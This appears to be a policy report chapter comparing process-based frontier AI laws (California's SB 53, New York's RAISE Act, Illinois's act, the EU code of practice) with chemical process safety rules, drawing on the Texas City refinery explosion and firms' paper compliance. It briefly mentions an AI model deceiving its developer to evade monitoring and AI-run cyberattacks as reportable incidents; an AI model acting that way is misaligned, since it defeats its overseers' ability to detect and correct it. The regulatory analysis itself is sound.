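British and Norwegian regulators review an offshore operator's safety plan before work begins. US pipeline inspectors review a plan once it is in place, with no deadline for doing so. Early review gives a regulator more influence, and Coglianese and Lazer think it is most useful where nobody can say in advance what an acceptable plan looks like, or where firms have reasons to hide things. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI.

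The main cost of process-based rules is staff. When the Transportation Research Board reported in 2018, the British and Norwegian agencies had relatively large expert workforces for fewer than 500 offshore facilities between them, while the US offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. The US inspectors made over 20,000 inspections a year, often visiting several facilities in a day with a checklist. A checklist does little to help inspectors judge whether a hazard analysis is sound, and the early audits of HACCP found inspectors who could not make that judgment.

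Approving models in advance is more feasible because there are few AI developers. If eight developers each released five models a year and every review took a team six weeks, about five teams could do the work. But six weeks is a long delay for a frontier model. A regulator could instead approve each developer's general plan once and inspect how the developer applies it to each model. That would be faster, but nobody outside the company would check a particular model's test results before release.

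How often inspectors need to visit depends on what they are checking. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a plant may clean its surfaces only when an inspector is present, but cannot easily remove a refrigerator between visits. An AI developer's security hardware is like the refrigerator, so occasional visits may be enough to check it. Those visits would reveal little about whether staff follow up alerts from the systems that monitor the developer's models, since staff could do this, like the cleaning, only when an inspector is present.

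### Public or private inspectors

Governments that cannot hire enough experts may let firms hire private ones. The US offshore regulator required outside audits of each operator's safety system within two years of its start and every three years after that. Private auditors can specialise and spread what they learn across many clients. Even a voluntary scheme can help an agency decide where to send its own inspectors, since firms that decline an audit are probably riskier on average. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the self-driving car company's plan might have led to more night-time testing before the fatal crash in Arizona.

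The drawback is that an auditor wants to keep its clients, so it may be slightly more lenient than a government inspector. The agency then has to judge whether the firm complied and, if it did not, whether the auditor should have noticed. Leniency could be a particular problem in frontier AI, where an auditor would have only about eight possible clients and would lose a large part of its market by offending one. That is a good reason for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor.

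## Process-based rules in current frontier AI law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have rules under which frontier developers write and follow their own safety frameworks. The rules differ most in who checks the developer's work and in the maximum penalty for a breach.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Any company that trains a model above the 10^26 threshold must publish a short report when it releases the model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments to each report.

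The statute, California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its security for unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the statute does not specify which approaches are good enough. According to an official analysis of the bill, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, but the bill sets no particular standards for what they disclose.

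SB 53 is more than a disclosure law, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine. But the developer can change the framework without approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore lawfully raise a threshold that it finds inconvenient.

SB 53 imposes some fixed duties. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of these duties limits how dangerous a model may be. A developer could release a model it had rated highly dangerous in its own tests without breaching the statute, as long as its framework allowed the release and the developer described the risk honestly. Ordinary liability law would still apply.

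The vetoed SB 1047 went further than SB 53. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it would have given developers a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, and let the state's attorney general seek damages if they failed. Developers would also have needed the ability to shut their models down completely, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Before passing SB 53, lawmakers responded to opponents' objections by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowing several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

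That last change means the state will learn about few near misses. If thieves steal a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The AI-run cyberattacks that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 would probably not have qualified as critical safety incidents.

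SB 53 gives the state some information about models that the public never sees. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. But the developer writes the summary, and METR needed the underlying data to reach its own view of Anthropic's research.

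### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending text on the New York State Senate website repeals the original article and replaces it with one modelled on SB 53. New York therefore dropped its broad limit on outcomes before the law's effective date in January 2027.

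The two legislatures share a statement of intent. They want more transparency, but say that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". In saying so, they openly admit that the laws leave the level of care largely to the companies.

New York's act creates an AI oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, as National Law Review explains. The act also provides for rulemaking, which could make the duties more specific over time. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a required share. This is a bright-line limit in form, since an official can easily see whether a company has filed. But the limit applies to unregistered developers, so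 a registered one can still build a dangerous model.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which also takes effect in January 2027. Its sponsor said the state should have safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Developers must report critical safety incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The law firm Akerman compares the act to US securities law, which makes companies disclose what they are selling but does not let officials decide which investments are good.

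The main new requirement in Illinois is an annual audit. From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to check its compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Lawmakers in California and New York had also considered audits but dropped them.

### The EU code of practice

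The EU's AI Act requires companies whose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Companies can show that they are doing so by signing the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that do not sign must satisfy the Commission by other means.

The code's safety and security chapter resembles the American laws but is more demanding. Developers send the Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each model. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

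The developer must define in advance what level of each risk it will accept, and may not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. None of the three states requires a developer to have such a stopping point. The stopping point is not a bright-line limit, however, because the developer chooses the level.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
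| What they write and follow | Public safety framework | Same | Same | Safety framework sent to the AI Office |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who checks | Attorney general, with no required audit | Oversight office and attorney general | Attorney general, with annual outside audit from 2028 | AI Office, usually with outside evaluators |
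| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Same as New York | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| Limit on risk set by the law | None | None | None | None, but the developer must set one and obey it |

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the state laws appear to be deliberately coordinated. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Companies could be comfortable even with strict laws, since one standard is cheaper to follow than fifty, but their comfort does suggest that the laws do not yet threaten to stop many releases.

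### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from a group of experts whom California's governor convened after vetoing SB 1047. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), bases its principles on "an ethos of 'trust but verify'". Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, November 2026) gives the fullest defence of this approach and advises California on carrying out the law.

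Singer and colleagues start from the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late, and from the premise that the companies "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". SB 53 therefore relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check what they say. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a similar argument in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

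This case is more modest than the claim that developers should decide how much risk to take. Singer and colleagues treat SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws, and write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". On that view, the fair test of the law in its first years is whether officials know more than they did before. The developers' private summaries probably help, but they would help more if officials could see the data behind them.

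SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the statute contains "no systematic way to verify compliance", and that the state will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues partly agree. They write that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

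Independent experts are also scarce. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves can bring knowledge into government, but they also make it harder to find a knowledgeable reviewer with no connection to a developer.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

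A law of this kind also has to define whom it covers. Dean Ball, the adviser who moved to OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan had argued in a 2025 Carnegie paper that the law should target companies rather than models. They call this entity-based regulation and compare it to the regulation of financial services and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. They suggest using a company's total annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing power, as the trigger.

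They argue in part that a threshold based on training compute is hard to apply, even apart from the problem that small models like o1-mini fall below it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count computing power used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed training run. A model that keeps learning after release has no obvious end to its training. If a covered model helps design a much more efficient successor, the successor might fall below the threshold despite being more capable. States could answer such questions differently, and a developer could adjust its methods to stay just under the threshold.

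Their other reason is that some dangers don't come from a particular model. A developer might leak the secret of a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety-critical system, and rules that apply model by model could miss both. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, before the developer has a finished model to test. Rules about how the company works can apply during training as well as after it.

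SB 53 applies its revenue test and framework duty to the company, but only after the company trains a model above the compute threshold. Revenue is a poor measure of research. A start-up that spent $5 billion a year on AI but sold nothing would escape the heavier duties, while a test based on research spending would cover it. But a spending test could also cover companies that spend heavily on AI without being near the frontier.

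Entity-based regulation works well with process-based rules but does not require them. A legislature could use research spending to decide which companies it regulates and then impose a fixed limit on all of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their proposal is compatible with requirements ranging from light to strict.

### Finding out whether developers comply

California currently relies heavily on AI developers' employees to report problems. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports it receives with their directors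 every quarter.

These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. An engineer on another team who notices that a safeguard has been switched off has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts but may not protect those who report a danger that breaks no law.

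Outside audits would make enforcement depend less on someone speaking up. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, but AI auditors lack the detailed common standards that accountants use, because each developer writes its own framework. An auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its framework could pass one that faithfully follows a poor framework. In Illinois, developers also hire their own auditors, who will have very few other clients.

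A more basic objection is that hardly anyone can do the required audits. Before the governor signed the Illinois bill, the Center for American Entrepreneurship argued in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) that "no infrastructure currently exists" for credible audits. The first audit duties begin 18 months after the signing, and the market may grow in that time, since companies seldom train auditors before audits are required.

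California has since tried to increase the supply of AI auditors. In September 2026, the governor signed two laws on the subject (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems and models. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The laws appear to determine who may act as an auditor but not to require frontier developers to hire one.

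The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements part of the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so until then the auditors will have no common federal standard to apply.

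Federal standards could eventually replace some state duties. All three state laws let developers meet certain obligations by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California, this option covers only incident reporting, and a developer that chooses it but doesn't meet the federal standard violates state law.

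### Enforcement so far and the ASSURE Act

Of the three states, only California could have penalised anyone by early December 2026, because the New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027. In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model undermining human control, and said the company had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

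To settle such a case, a court would have to decide what the company had promised, but not whether the release was safe. The release could have been lawful even if it was dangerous, if OpenAI's reading were right, or a breach even if it was harmless, if the Midas Project's were.

The possible fine is also small. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to test for a dangerous capability, testing was worthwhile only if the expected penalty exceeded $19 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Even if the state were certain to catch the developer, it would have to prove about 20 violations and win the maximum each time to reach that amount. A public finding against a developer might cost it more than the fine in lost customers, but this is hard to predict. The European maximum would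 be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover, although the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

California legislators are already trying to strengthen SB 53. On 7 December 2026, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports the bill, summarises it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". AB 1 would lower the training threshold to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. It also has provisions on emergency shutdown and a new state centre for frontier AI. The attorney general, who would enforce it, is a co-sponsor. SB 27, introduced the same day, would go beyond process-based rules by limiting the computing power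 developers devote to AI research.

AB 1 keeps the duty to publish a framework and differs from SB 53 mainly in requiring embedded evaluators. METR's staff did similar work at Anthropic, but only by invitation. An evaluator with a legal right to work inside a company could watch how its staff respond to safety alerts on an ordinary day, while an annual auditor would mostly have to reconstruct those responses from the company's records.

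## Process safety management and the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion

No disaster has yet tested SB 53 or the laws modelled on it. The US rule on process safety management (PSM) has a much longer record. Since 1992, it has required plants that handle dangerous chemicals to manage their own risks. It covered BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, when an explosion there killed 15 people in March 2005.

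### What PSM requires

A toxic release at Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people in 1984, and an explosion at a petrochemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 in 1989. In 1990, Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, to write a rule to prevent rare but catastrophic accidents like these. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes, recounts this history in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), its report on the Texas City explosion.

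A plant that PSM covers must:

- analyse what could go wrong in each process, including the danger to nearby buildings;
- keep records of how it designed its equipment, such as the size of its pressure-relief systems;
- write operating procedures and set safe limits;
- review the risks before it changes equipment, chemicals or procedures, a duty known as management of change;
- test and maintain its equipment, known as mechanical integrity;
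- investigate incidents;
- audit its own compliance every three years.

These duties mostly let the plant decide the result. One partial exception requires equipment to meet "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". For refineries, these are often standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, so some of PSM's fixed limits come from the firms it regulates.

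### How the tower overflowed

On the morning of 23 March 2005, operators restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while letting almost none out. The written procedure required them to keep liquid flowing to storage, but an operator closed the valve after a confused exchange about which storage tanks were full.

The tower's level gauge measured only a five-foot span near the bottom. BP had not calibrated it for the liquid's actual density at operating temperature, and its reading fell while the tower filled. At 1:04 p.m., the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the gauge showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm had failed to sound. Operators could not check the level by eye because the sight glass had been too dirty to see through for several years.

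Ten minutes later, liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the side of the tower. The weight of the liquid in the pipe forced open three relief valves, which released about 51,900 gallons into a drum with a 113-foot stack. The stack was open to the air and had no flare to burn off escaping vapour. The drum overflowed, and liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated as it fell, forming a cloud. An idling pickup truck probably ignited it.

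The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Those killed were all contractors who were not needed for the startup. They were working in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

### What happened to each duty

Process safety management (PSM) rules included a duty that should have caught almost every failure that led to the explosion. Some of those failures began under Amoco, which owned the refinery until merging with BP at the end of 1998.

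| What went wrong | PSM duty | What the refinery did |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge and alarm failed | Mechanical integrity | Put off a repair to the gauge because it would delay the startup |
| Operators overfilled the tower | Written procedures | Certified an outdated procedure as current every year |
| Nobody had planned for an overflow | Hazard analysis | Missed the danger in 1993, 1998 and 2003 |
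| The drum was too small | Design records | Never finished a study of the unit's relief system |
| Earlier releases led to no change | Incident investigation | Investigated three of eight serious releases between 1994 and 2004 |
| People were working beside the unit | Management of change | Reviewed one of ten trailers |

The first and third failures reinforced each other. A safety review concluded that overfilling was not a credible danger because the tower had a level gauge and an alarm. But the hazard analyses had not identified an overflow as a danger, so the refinery left those instruments off its list of critical equipment and maintained them badly. Another tower in the same unit had overflowed in 1994 after its operators relied on a faulty gauge, but neither of the later analyses considered that incident.

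The written procedure told operators to fill the tower until the gauge read 50%, but in 15 of the last 19 startups they filled it past the top of the gauge's range. They did this out of a reasonable concern that too little liquid could damage a furnace. Managers had computer records of the overfilling but never looked into it.

The refinery reviewed only one trailer, the one in which 12 of the 15 victims died. The reviewers correctly noted on a checklist that it would stand within 350 feet of a process unit, which meant that they had to analyse the explosion risk. None of them had the training to do this, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Contractors moved in while two safety questions from the review were still open.

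The three-yearly audits were better at finding problems. In 2004, auditors reported that the refinery had no sizing calculations for many of its relief valves, and that it had known this for about ten years. The refinery had given itself until 31 March 2005 to review the relief valves in the unit that exploded, but had not finished when the explosion happened eight days before the deadline. The refinery completed 95% of its process-safety tasks in 2002 but only 79% in 2004. The manager in charge said the rate had fallen since the company stopped counting it towards bonuses.

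### OSHA's inspections and the injury rate

OSHA intended to enforce PSM mainly through long, planned inspections that compare a plant's documents with what its workers do. Between 1995 and March 2005, federal and state inspectors made 57 of these inspections across eight targeted industries with about 2,800 plants. At that rate, a plant could expect an inspection roughly every 500 years. Federal inspectors made nine of the 57, none of them at a refinery.

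OSHA made one planned PSM inspection of the Texas City refinery, in 1998, under a separate local programme. Its other visits followed accidents, complaints or referrals. An official at the agency's Houston South office told investigators that the office's team of three or four people was the only fully trained and experienced PSM inspection team in the country. In Britain, specialists spent 80 to 150 days a year on planned inspections of each of the nine refineries.

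The penalties were also small. In the 20 years before the explosion, ten workers died at the site, and OSHA collected $77,860 in fines. In 2002, engineers noted that the refinery could save $150,000 on a new flare line by making it too small to serve the unit that later exploded. The refinery manager chose the smaller line, which saved almost twice the amount of those fines. With penalties this small, the firm had little reason to spend the money, as Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts.

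OSHA chose which workplaces to inspect largely by their injury rates. Most injuries at a refinery come from simple accidents such as falls, which have little to do with the chance of an explosion. OSHA's standard rate did not include deaths. Texas City's rate was about a third of the industry average, which made the refinery look very safe. OSHA had recognised the problem in 1990, when it reported that petrochemical plants had fewer injuries than other factories and promised to take the risk of catastrophe into account. But during the 1990s it began collecting injury data for individual sites, which probably made injury rates more important in how it chose sites to inspect.

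BP also relied on the injury rate. In July 2004, the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. Three workers died at the refinery that year. Executives considered intervening at Texas City but did not, because the injury rate had improved.

After the explosion, the Chemical Safety Board urged BP to set up an independent panel, chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Izundu reports in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that the panel concluded BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires, explosions and leaks. The panel found serious weaknesses at all five of BP's US refineries, and its report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) warns that other companies probably had similar ones. The report adds that a long period without an accident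 can make matters worse, because "people can forget to be afraid".

BP already had a better indicator. The number of times that dangerous material escaped from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If the leaks were independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(399 + 607) ≈ 32

The increase of 208 is more than six times that, so chance is very unlikely to explain it, though better reporting might account for some of it. BP recorded these figures but did not use them to manage the refinery.

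### Three explanations

A critic of process-based rules could blame PSM itself, because it relied on the refinery to identify its own dangers. Three successive hazard analyses missed the one that caused the deaths. PSM's management of change requirement covered equipment and procedures but not budgets or staffing. BP told the refinery to cut costs by 25% in 1999 and proposed another 25% cut for 2005. The refinery's training department shrank from 28 staff in 1998 to eight in 2004. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board believes the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed the safety effects of such changes.

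But the refinery also failed to do much of what PSM did require. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations of its rules, many of them related to PSM. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well the rule works when a plant follows it, though it does help show how long a plant can ignore such a rule before anyone outside notices.

Enforcement was weak, but more inspections alone would not have been enough. OSHA inspected the refinery several times after fatal accidents without recognising the likelihood of a catastrophe. Useful inspections would have required people who could tell a good hazard analysis from a bad one. Even skilled regulators cannot prevent every accident, and BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had a series of serious incidents in 2000.

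The misleading injury rate helps explain why the company and the regulator were both so complacent, but it is only part of the explanation, because BP's managers had much clearer warnings. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 workers reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's own safety plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

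Managers with that information needed a stronger reason to act more than they needed another indicator. Accounts differ on how far money held them back. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reports that the Baker panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to save money, while the Chemical Safety Board blamed "drastic cost-cutting". Both findings could be right, since a company can cut budgets without intending to make a plant dangerous.

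Enforcement seems to have been the largest failure. The audits and lists of unfinished work that PSM required of the refinery contained a good deal of evidence that it was dangerous. But hardly anyone from the government read them, and the company faced almost no penalty for leaving the problems unfixed.

### Whether a fixed rule would have prevented the deaths

A ban on occupied trailers near process units would very probably have saved the 15 contractors who were killed. It would not have prevented the explosion, which also shattered windows up to three-quarters of a mile away. But the ban would have cost little, because the refinery put the trailers there mainly for convenience. An inspector could also have checked compliance by measuring the distance between the trailers and the units.

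The industry knew enough to write at least a rough version of such a rule. In 1995, API published guidance on buildings near process units, but the guidance set no minimum distance and let each company choose its own criteria. Amoco used a distance of 350 feet, but only to decide when further analysis was needed. In 2003, BP's refinery maintenance planners discussed whether to change where they put trailers, because risk studies had shown that explosions could reach the trailers.

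Nobody knew exactly how far trailers had to be from process units to be safe. The Chemical Safety Board found that API and the refinery had both underestimated the danger to people in trailers. API's figures came mostly from earthquakes, bombs and windstorms, and from buildings sturdier than trailers, so a limit based on them might have been too short in some places. But even a crude ban on trailers within 350 feet would have required moving the one in which most of the victims died.

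A rule against open vent stacks would have been more expensive and less certain to work. A flare burns vapour, but the refinery would also have needed a drum large enough to hold the liquid. At Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, a tower overfilled in a similar way. That unit had a flare, but a pipe from the flare's drum failed, which led to an explosion. Still, a properly sized drum and flare would probably have prevented the Texas City explosion or made it much smaller.

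Amoco knew that open stacks were dangerous. Its safety standard, first issued in 1977, barred new ones and required refineries to phase out old ones when they made major changes. The refinery replaced the drum and stack in 1997 without adding a flare. BP managers later said the standard did not apply because the new equipment was like the old, but the standard contained no such exception.

OSHA also identified the problem in 1992, when it cited the refinery over a similar stack in another unit and suggested a flare as a solution. Amoco replied that the design met industry standards, and OSHA withdrew the citation in a settlement two years later. The relevant API guide listed 16 causes of excess pressure but did not mention overfilling a tower. An inspector who relied on industry guidance therefore had little basis for challenging the design, even though Amoco's own engineers wanted to replace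 it.

There is also direct evidence that a fixed rule would have changed what the company did. In 1992, Amoco's planners left separate funding for flares out of a ten-year budget because they thought federal and state regulators were unlikely to require them. A year later, the company rejected a wider project to remove all the open stacks, because it would have cost $400 million.

It is easy to pick the right rule after an accident. Before 2005, a regulator might have written dozens of limits without thinking to include one on trailers. Hindsight matters much less for vent stacks, because OSHA had identified the danger 13 years before the explosion. OSHA could have written a rule without knowing more than the refinery's engineers, by making Amoco's internal standard binding on every refinery. If regulators did this often, however, companies might stop writing strict internal standards.

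### Changes since 2005

OSHA fined BP $21 million, then the largest penalty in the agency's history. The fine was about 2% of the refinery's 2004 profit. In 2009, OSHA said BP had still not fixed many of the problems, and the company paid a further $50.6 million in 2010. BP also paid a $50 million criminal fine under environmental law.

The clearest new limits came from industry. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, the American Petroleum Institute (API) wrote a standard that bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas. The 2014 edition of its guide to relief systems requires safer alternatives to open stacks where escaping vapour could explode. Another standard defines process safety indicators, so companies no longer have to rely on injury rates. By March 2025, 25 of the Board's 26 recommendations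 were closed.

OSHA also strengthened enforcement. Its *Process Safety Management* lists an inspection programme for refineries from 2009 and one for chemical plants from 2017. But the agency has barely changed the rule. In its one open recommendation, the Board asks OSHA to extend the rule's management-of-change requirements to mergers, staffing and budget cuts.

*The Need for Process Safety Management Regulatory Reform* (Johnson, 2024) describes another gap that has lasted since 1992. PSM exempts flammable liquids in many storage tanks at normal pressure. In 2002, the Chemical Safety Board first asked OSHA to cover such tanks. In 2019, a leaking pump at a tank terminal in Deer Park, Texas, started a fire that burned for three days and destroyed 15 tanks. Because of the exemption, the company did not have to analyse the hazards of the tank where the fire began.

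The company also said that a parallel rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not apply, because the mixture in the tank had a flammability rating of 3 rather than 4. Even with a process-based rule, the government has to keep what the rule covers up to date, and may be slow to do so. California could face the same problem with SB 53's threshold for training compute.

Serious refinery accidents have continued. In 2022, a release and fire killed two workers at a BP-operated refinery in Toledo, Ohio. In its report, the Chemical Safety Board again urged companies to learn from past vessel overflows.

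California went further than OSHA after a large fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Its 2017 rule makes refineries review the safety effects of organisational changes, the duty OSHA still has not added. It also makes them consider removing a hazard before they rely on alarms or procedures to control it. The EPA adopted some similar ideas in 2024, including outside audits after certain accidents, and most of the new duties were due to start in 2027. In 2025, under a new administration, the agency said it would reconsider them.

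### How far the comparison with AI holds

PSM was stricter than SB 53 in some respects. It required regular audits and held equipment to a standard of good engineering, and SB 53 has no equivalent of either. The best reason to still expect SB 53 to work better than PSM did at Texas City is probably that there are far fewer companies to oversee. OSHA and the EPA had about 15,000 hazardous sites, while California has about eight large developers.

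AI companies could also make BP's mistake with indicators. A developer can easily count how often its model gives rude answers or refuses a reasonable request. Those figures may improve every month while the model becomes more capable of helping with a cyberattack. A regulator that used these figures to choose which companies to inspect would repeat OSHA's error.

The comparison with AI is weakest on prior knowledge of the hazards. By 2003, a specialist had collected 900 cases of malfunctions in distillation towers, many of which involved too much liquid at the bottom. Trevor Kletz, an expert on process safety, wrote that industrial accidents happen "because we do not use available knowledge". Nobody could say that with confidence about a future AI catastrophe. The case for banning trailers near process units is based on decades of experience with explosions, but most of the dangers SB 53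 covers have no comparable record.

Texas City is therefore good evidence for fixed limits on hazards that engineers understand, but weaker evidence for limits on hazards they do not. It also gives little support to process-based rules. Those rules rely on a developer's own analysis to find dangers that nobody has yet identified, and the refinery's analysts missed one that their industry had known about for years.

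## Gaming and paper compliance when firms design their own safety systems

Every year, the Texas City refinery certified an outdated startup procedure as current, which met the process safety rule on paper but did not stop operators from overfilling the tower. Critics of process-based rules expect this to happen often, because the firm writes the plan and supplies most of the evidence that it follows it. But firms can comply on paper in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

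| What the firm does | Why it does it | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifies records | Lying is cheaper than fixing the problem | Someone else repeating the measurement |
| Leaves a hazard out of its plan | Listing a hazard creates costly duties | A reviewer who already knows the hazards |
| Tunes a model or metric | Several methods are defensible, and one gives a cheaper answer | Comparing the firm's predictions with what happens |
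| Writes sincere paperwork that changes nothing | A finished document satisfies everyone who asks for one | Watching people work |

Only falsifying records has to involve a lie. The other three are harder to punish and probably more common.

### Falsified records

A firm that cares only about money will falsify a record when fixing the problem would cost more than the expected penalty for lying. An outside auditor should make the lie easier to catch, but may not if the firm chooses and pays the auditor.

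Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant normally hires its own auditor. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but independent teams that repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

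The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups and left one under the old system. For the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and re-measured a random sample of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it did not. Plants under the new system reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports.

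This is unusually good evidence because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. It can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced several together. It also depended on a second team being able to remeasure the pollution.

### Hazards that the plan leaves out

A juice plant only has to control, monitor and keep records of the microbes it lists as hazards. If it leaves one out, an inspector who just compares the plant with its own plan will find nothing wrong.

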